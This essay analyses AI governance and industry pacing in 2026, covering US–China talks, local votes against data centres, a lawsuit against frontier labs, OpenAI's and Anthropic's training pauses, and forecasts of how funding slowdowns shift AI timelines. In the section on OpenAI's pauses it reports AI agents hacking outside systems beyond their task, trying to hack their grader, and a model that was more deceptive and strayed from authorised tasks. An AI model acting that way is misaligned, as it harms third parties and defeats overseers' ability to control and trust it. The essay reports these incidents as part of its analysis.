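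Talks between the United States and China have produced ways to communicate about AI but no limits on it. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that agreement did not appear in any written statement.

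None of this would stop either country from training a larger model, but a hotline could reduce the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. In theoretical models where two states can both hold back if they trust each other, such contact is a plausible first step, but each side would then have to be able to check what the other was training.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, so for now the plan doesn't bind even British companies.

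### Ballots and a lawsuit

American voters have been more willing than Congress to obstruct the industry. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

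Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These objections apply equally to any data centre, whether it trains a superintelligence or stores photographs, so the votes are weak evidence of whether the public supports general AI. They do make it more expensive to develop. A developer turned away by one town can usually build elsewhere, but it may have to accept more expensive land, promise to pay for new power lines or wait longer for a grid connection. If refusals spread as they did for nuclear power, companies could have the money for data centres but lack sites for them. Gulf states would then become more attractive locations.

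On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The courts have not ruled on this novel use of the law.

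The lawsuit is awkward for the companies whether or not it succeeds. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company selling shares has to disclose serious risks, and the plaintiffs can then quote the disclosure in court. This weakens the idea that such warnings are just marketing.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down three times in the second half of 2026, each time after something had gone wrong. The first slowdown came after a group of its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives a second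 reason for caution: early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyber-attacks in the company's safety rules.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In October, it cut off live internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

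OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model.

Shelving the model may still have cost OpenAI revenue. Its sales stalled that autumn. Competition from Anthropic alone could explain this, but a company with nothing new to sell for part of the autumn is likely to lose some customers, and OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

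Investors also seemed to value the company less. In late September OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu, but by November the figure was $1.25 trillion. Flat sales are enough to explain the fall, so it can't be attributed to caution.

OpenAI made these pauses only after accidents, so it may have been protecting itself from customers, courts and regulators rather than putting safety first. Basu notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Whatever the motive, the consequences of accidents had become serious enough by 2026 that OpenAI interrupted training even though it was losing money and trailing its main rival in revenue.

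### Anthropic's delay

Many people building AI wanted a way to slow down before their employers acted. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had also argued, as quoted in Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

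Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace across the industry, citing the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed outside evaluators inside every laboratory, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him within a day, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors, so it profits whoever wins and has little to gain from a slowdown.

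*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objected to letting Anthropic's Dario Amodei set the pace of development. Anthropic was leading the race at the time, and the leader usually has the most to gain from keeping competitors in their current order. The company was also preparing to sell shares by describing a market worth $30 trillion.

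Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company needed time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic has paused model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

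Critics thought the offer was far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay will delay dangerous capabilities by only days. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

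One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and have plenty of work to do on them anyway. Another reader defended the refusal to stop alone, arguing that if things had an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic developing AI quickly and 60 per cent with a rival doing so, stopping would make the world less safe. But every laboratory can believe this about itself, in which case they all race, although at most one of them can be the safest.

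Amodei argues that a leading company can push others towards safer practices, for example because talented recruits tell the employers they rejected why they chose Anthropic. He calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic's lead also pushes others to develop AI faster, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Recruitment is still an incentive to be careful, because good researchers are scarce, and if they prefer careful employers, a laboratory that takes fewer risks can hire better people.

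### Limits that laboratories agree on

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all frontier laboratories accept limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's view that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding.

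An agreement of this kind needs a way to measure capability. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes it as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a text of N pieces,

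perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If a model gave the correct pieces of a two-piece text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower is better. Developers usually lower perplexity by pretraining larger models on more data, so a limit on perplexity would to some extent be a limit on pretraining expenditure.

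Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to the measure on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026), though he also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan therefore expects a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, the limit would redirect research spending more than reduce it.

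Laboratories could also profit from agreeing to limits. In the earlier example, two laboratories each pay $8 billion for a better model and gain no customers, so together they would save $16 billion if neither built it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company's support for a joint slowdown is therefore weaker evidence that it is concerned about safety than slowing down alone would be. Competition authorities are suspicious of rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Developers outside the agreement would also put it under strain, because Chinese open-weight models would catch up and prices would fall.

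### What holding back costs

Anthropic's delay of one pretraining run appears to have cost much less than stopping all research would have. The company's contractual payments average about $8 billion every six weeks, and it has to make many of them whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Stopping all research for six weeks would waste more than $5 billion. When it delays a single run, it can use the same chips for smaller experiments or to improve existing models. Long computing contracts therefore give laboratories a financial reason to prefer partial pauses to complete ones.

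Lost sales could cost more. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter rate and the delay set all its growth back by six weeks, its revenue at any later date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because the company could keep improving and selling its existing models.

Shareholders didn't seem worried by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading afterwards, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. That added about $130 billion to the company's value. The shares had been below $83 the week before, so swings of this size were ordinary, and other news may have helped. But investors who thought six weeks could decide a winner-takes-all race would probably have sold. Shareholders may have thought that Anthropic's lead was safe, that rivals would slow down too, or that a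 serious accident would cost the company more than the wait.

The pauses also had no visible effect on construction. Hyperscalers' spending kept rising quickly in the third quarter, when OpenAI twice stopped some of its training. Companies that build data centres plan years ahead, so a pause of a few weeks gives them no reason to cancel anything. A year-long halt would be different, because laboratories would have to pay for chips they couldn't fully use and would probably ask to renegotiate their contracts.

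In Grossman and Shapiro's model of a patent race, evenly matched rivals spend the most in the last stage, and nothing about the prize gives them a reason to hesitate. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both hesitated while saying that automated AI research was close. This is some evidence that danger can make continuing less valuable, even for a company near the front. The evidence is limited because OpenAI stopped after accidents and Anthropic's delay was short enough to keep it in contention. If either company kept waiting after a rival had clearly overtaken it, that would be much stronger evidence that fear of the technology can outweigh fear of losing.

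## What a funding slowdown would do to arrival dates

A fall in funding would leave a laboratory with fewer chips than it had planned for, possibly for years, whereas a pause of a few weeks leaves it with all its chips and staff. With fewer chips, the laboratory would train smaller models and run fewer experiments. Its algorithms would then improve more slowly, because researchers mostly find better methods by trying them out. The shortage of chips and the slower improvement in algorithms would both reduce growth in effective compute.

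Lower spending would rarely shrink the total amount of computing, at least at first. Suppose a company has bought 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of computing in successive years and still uses all 15. If it buys 16 units the next year, its total roughly doubles. If it buys 8, the total grows by 53 per cent, and if it buys only 4, it still grows by 27 per cent. Laboratories that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, are more exposed, because they would lose computing they already use if they couldn't pay.

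### How much time a slowdown costs

Suppose that transformative AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. The true figure is unknown, but the example shows how delays build up. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

years = log(1,000) / log(g)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 10-fold throughout | 3.0 years |
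| 3-fold for two years, then 10-fold | 4.0 years |
| 10-fold for two years, then 3-fold | 4.1 years |
| 3-fold throughout | 6.3 years |
| 1.5-fold throughout | 17.0 years |

Effective compute could grow tenfold a year if the amount of computing grew 3.3-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. If computing stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 3-fold a year and transformative AI would arrive 3.3 years later than with tenfold growth. If algorithmic gains also slowed to 1.5-fold a year, because laboratories could run no more experiments than before, it would arrive 14 years later. The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on how much algorithmic progress relies on growth in computing.

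A temporary slump would cause a much shorter delay. Two years of slow growth followed by a full recovery would delay transformative AI by about one year. A permanent slowdown that began after two good years would cause about the same delay, because most of the work would already be done.

### Now or much later

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that either AI would begin to transform the economy by about 2030 or its progress would slow markedly. The computing power used for AI was tripling every year and the research workforce was growing fast, but Todd expected both to reach limits between 2028 and 2032. Another tenfold increase in the size of training runs after 2028 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the big technology companies' annual profits, and the next would cost trillions. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs ever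 more researchers. If by then AI had not begun to do research or bring in enough revenue to fund its own growth, the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall. Todd put the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, though his estimate for the faster one ranged from 30 to 80 per cent "depending on the day".

Money has been less of a limit than Todd expected. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, although they now depend partly on outside finance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Superforecasters, who are forecasters with unusually good track records, had expected $90 billion by December.

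But tripling can't last long. If a dollar buys 35 per cent more computing each year, companies have to spend 2.2 times as much each year to triple the computing they buy. Starting from $730 billion, they would spend $3.6 trillion in 2028 and about $18 trillion in 2030, roughly a seventh of today's world output. Morgan Stanley forecasts that spending will grow by only 12 per cent in 2028. At that rate, companies would buy about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, which would put the slowdown at the early end of Todd's range.

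OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and at that rate it would have more than 50,000 by 2030. It may not need that many, because AI now does a growing share of the research.

Progress has also been faster than Todd projected. He forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had solved 94 per cent by September 2026. This makes the fast outcome more likely, since AI will have come further before growth in computing slows. Arrival could also fall between "by 2030" and "much later". If AI is nearly transformative when the slowdown begins, even slow growth could make it transformative within a few years.

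### Models of a compute slowdown

The most direct study is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It measures progress by the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the computing used for research also grew at a steady rate.

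In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve only as fast as growth in computing for experiments allows. This gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. The ratio λ/β compares how much extra experiments help (λ) with how quickly new ideas become harder to find (β). If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The horizon would then take about five years to grow from eight hours to one month of working time, instead of two and a half. If the model also includes human researchers and only compute slows, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

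Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 spending projection, in which computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Requiring 80 per cent reliability lengthens the delay from four years to seven. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

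They tested one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, but levelled off slightly for the largest models. Allowing for this levelling-off raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, so the forecast is rough.

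The model's projected dates are already too late, because time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the long-run trend. By the model's logic, this faster growth also shortens the delays, since AI passes more milestones before growth in computing power slows. The largest doubt about the model is its assumption that there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. If that happened, a shortage of money would delay progress much less.

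Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a slowdown that could happen without a crash in investment. Investors who fund AI in stages have to wait for each stage's results, and the waits get longer as the projects grow. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI guesses that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year, which would push a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. That estimate is uncertain, and elsewhere the article implies eight months instead of a year. A laboratory could hide the slowdown for a year or two by moving computing from other uses into training.

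A better guide to a severe crash is a calculation made with a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It compares a company whose research computing stays fixed with one that loses nine tenths of it. The second company takes about six times as long between milestones, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. The factor is below ten because better algorithms get more out of each remaining chip. But the company with less computing needs more of these improvements to reach the same ability, and each is harder to find than the last. A company would probably have to go bankrupt to lose that much computing, since it would keep its existing chips if it only stopped buying new ones.

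### Why a six-week delay costs two or three days

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. Lifland reports that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The median is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

The estimate is so small because research continues, using the chips that the training run would have used. When the run starts, it can use whatever Anthropic's staff and AI agents have found in the meantime.

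A rule that applies to every new model delays progress far more. Lifland projects that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed the wait because each model helps to build the next, so the lost time adds up.

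A long funding slowdown would resemble the waiting rule more than the single delay, because it would hold back every generation of models. It would also reduce the experiments that keep progress going during a pause.

### Computing or automated researchers

METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Based on this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. If the forecast is right, a fall in spending that began in 2028 would come too late to prevent the automation of AI research, though it could still delay later progress.

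In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that growth in computing for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. That part would fade if laboratories stopped adding chips. Tadepalli also points out that automating AI research may not quickly produce AI that is expert at everything else, because laboratories might still have to collect data from other fields. Both objections make continued funding more important. METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration is too tentative to settle the question.

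### The survey medians

Broader surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey carried out in April and May. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
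- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked for the year in which most of its panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both groups put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 per cent. The experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and an even chance by some time in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate questions.

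The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary does not mention funding or give a forecast that assumes investment falls. The medians therefore reflect whatever each person assumed about funding, and nobody can separate out the effect of those assumptions.

The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed the same panel in late 2025 for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert then expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17 per cent a year. Some panellists explained their answers by calling the boom a bubble. Morgan Stanley now expects the four largest hyperscalers alone to reach 144 gigawatts by 2028. If the panellists still expected such slow construction in the spring of 2026, their late dates rested partly on an investment forecast that now looks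 far too low.

### A crash as lost money and as evidence

A stock-market crash would reduce the money available for AI, and it might also be a sign that investors had learned something discouraging about the technology. In a forum debate in October 2025, one participant argued that language models had basic weaknesses, that further scaling was becoming less useful and less affordable, and that the investment boom was therefore a bubble. He or she asked whether believers in near-term AGI would change their minds if it burst. Another participant answered that finance matters both as an input to AGI and as an indicator of it. But markets can also fall because of a crisis over Taiwan or a struggling company's withdrawal, which would be little evidence about whether the technology works. Anyone who would lower their expectations for AI after a crash should also raise them during a boom.

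To keep the effects apart, a forecaster can first ask how likely a crash would be if the present method worked, and how likely if it were stalling. The odds that the method works then change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a crash if it works ÷ chance of a crash if it stalls)

Suppose the forecaster starts out 60 per cent confident that the method works, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a crash is half as likely when the method works as when it doesn't, seeing one lowers the odds to 0.75 to 1, or 43 per cent. If the crash is equally likely either way, as it might be after a sudden rise in interest rates, the forecaster's confidence stays at 60 per cent.

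The effect of losing funding needs a separate calculation. Suppose a method that keeps working has an 80 per cent chance of producing transformative AI within ten years at present funding, but a 50 per cent chance after a crash. Suppose also that if the method stalls, some other approach has a 10 per cent chance, with or without a crash. The table gives the overall chance within ten years.

| | 60% confident in the method | 43% confident in the method |
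|---|---|---|
| Funding continues | 52% | 40% |
| Funding falls | 34% | 27% |

A funding crash with an outside cause lowers the forecast from 52 to 34 per cent, entirely because of the lost money. If the crash also suggests that the method is stalling, the forecast drops to 27 per cent. If a government replaced all the lost money, the forecast would recover only to 40 per cent, because public funding can't make a stalled method work.

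The telecommunications crash was mainly financial, since internet traffic kept growing. The best test of whether an AI crash was similar would be whether larger models and more experiments were still producing the expected gains when share prices fell. Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same news twice. If a disappointing model came out in March and caused AI shares to collapse in April, forecasters who had already lowered their confidence in March should lower it very little in April.
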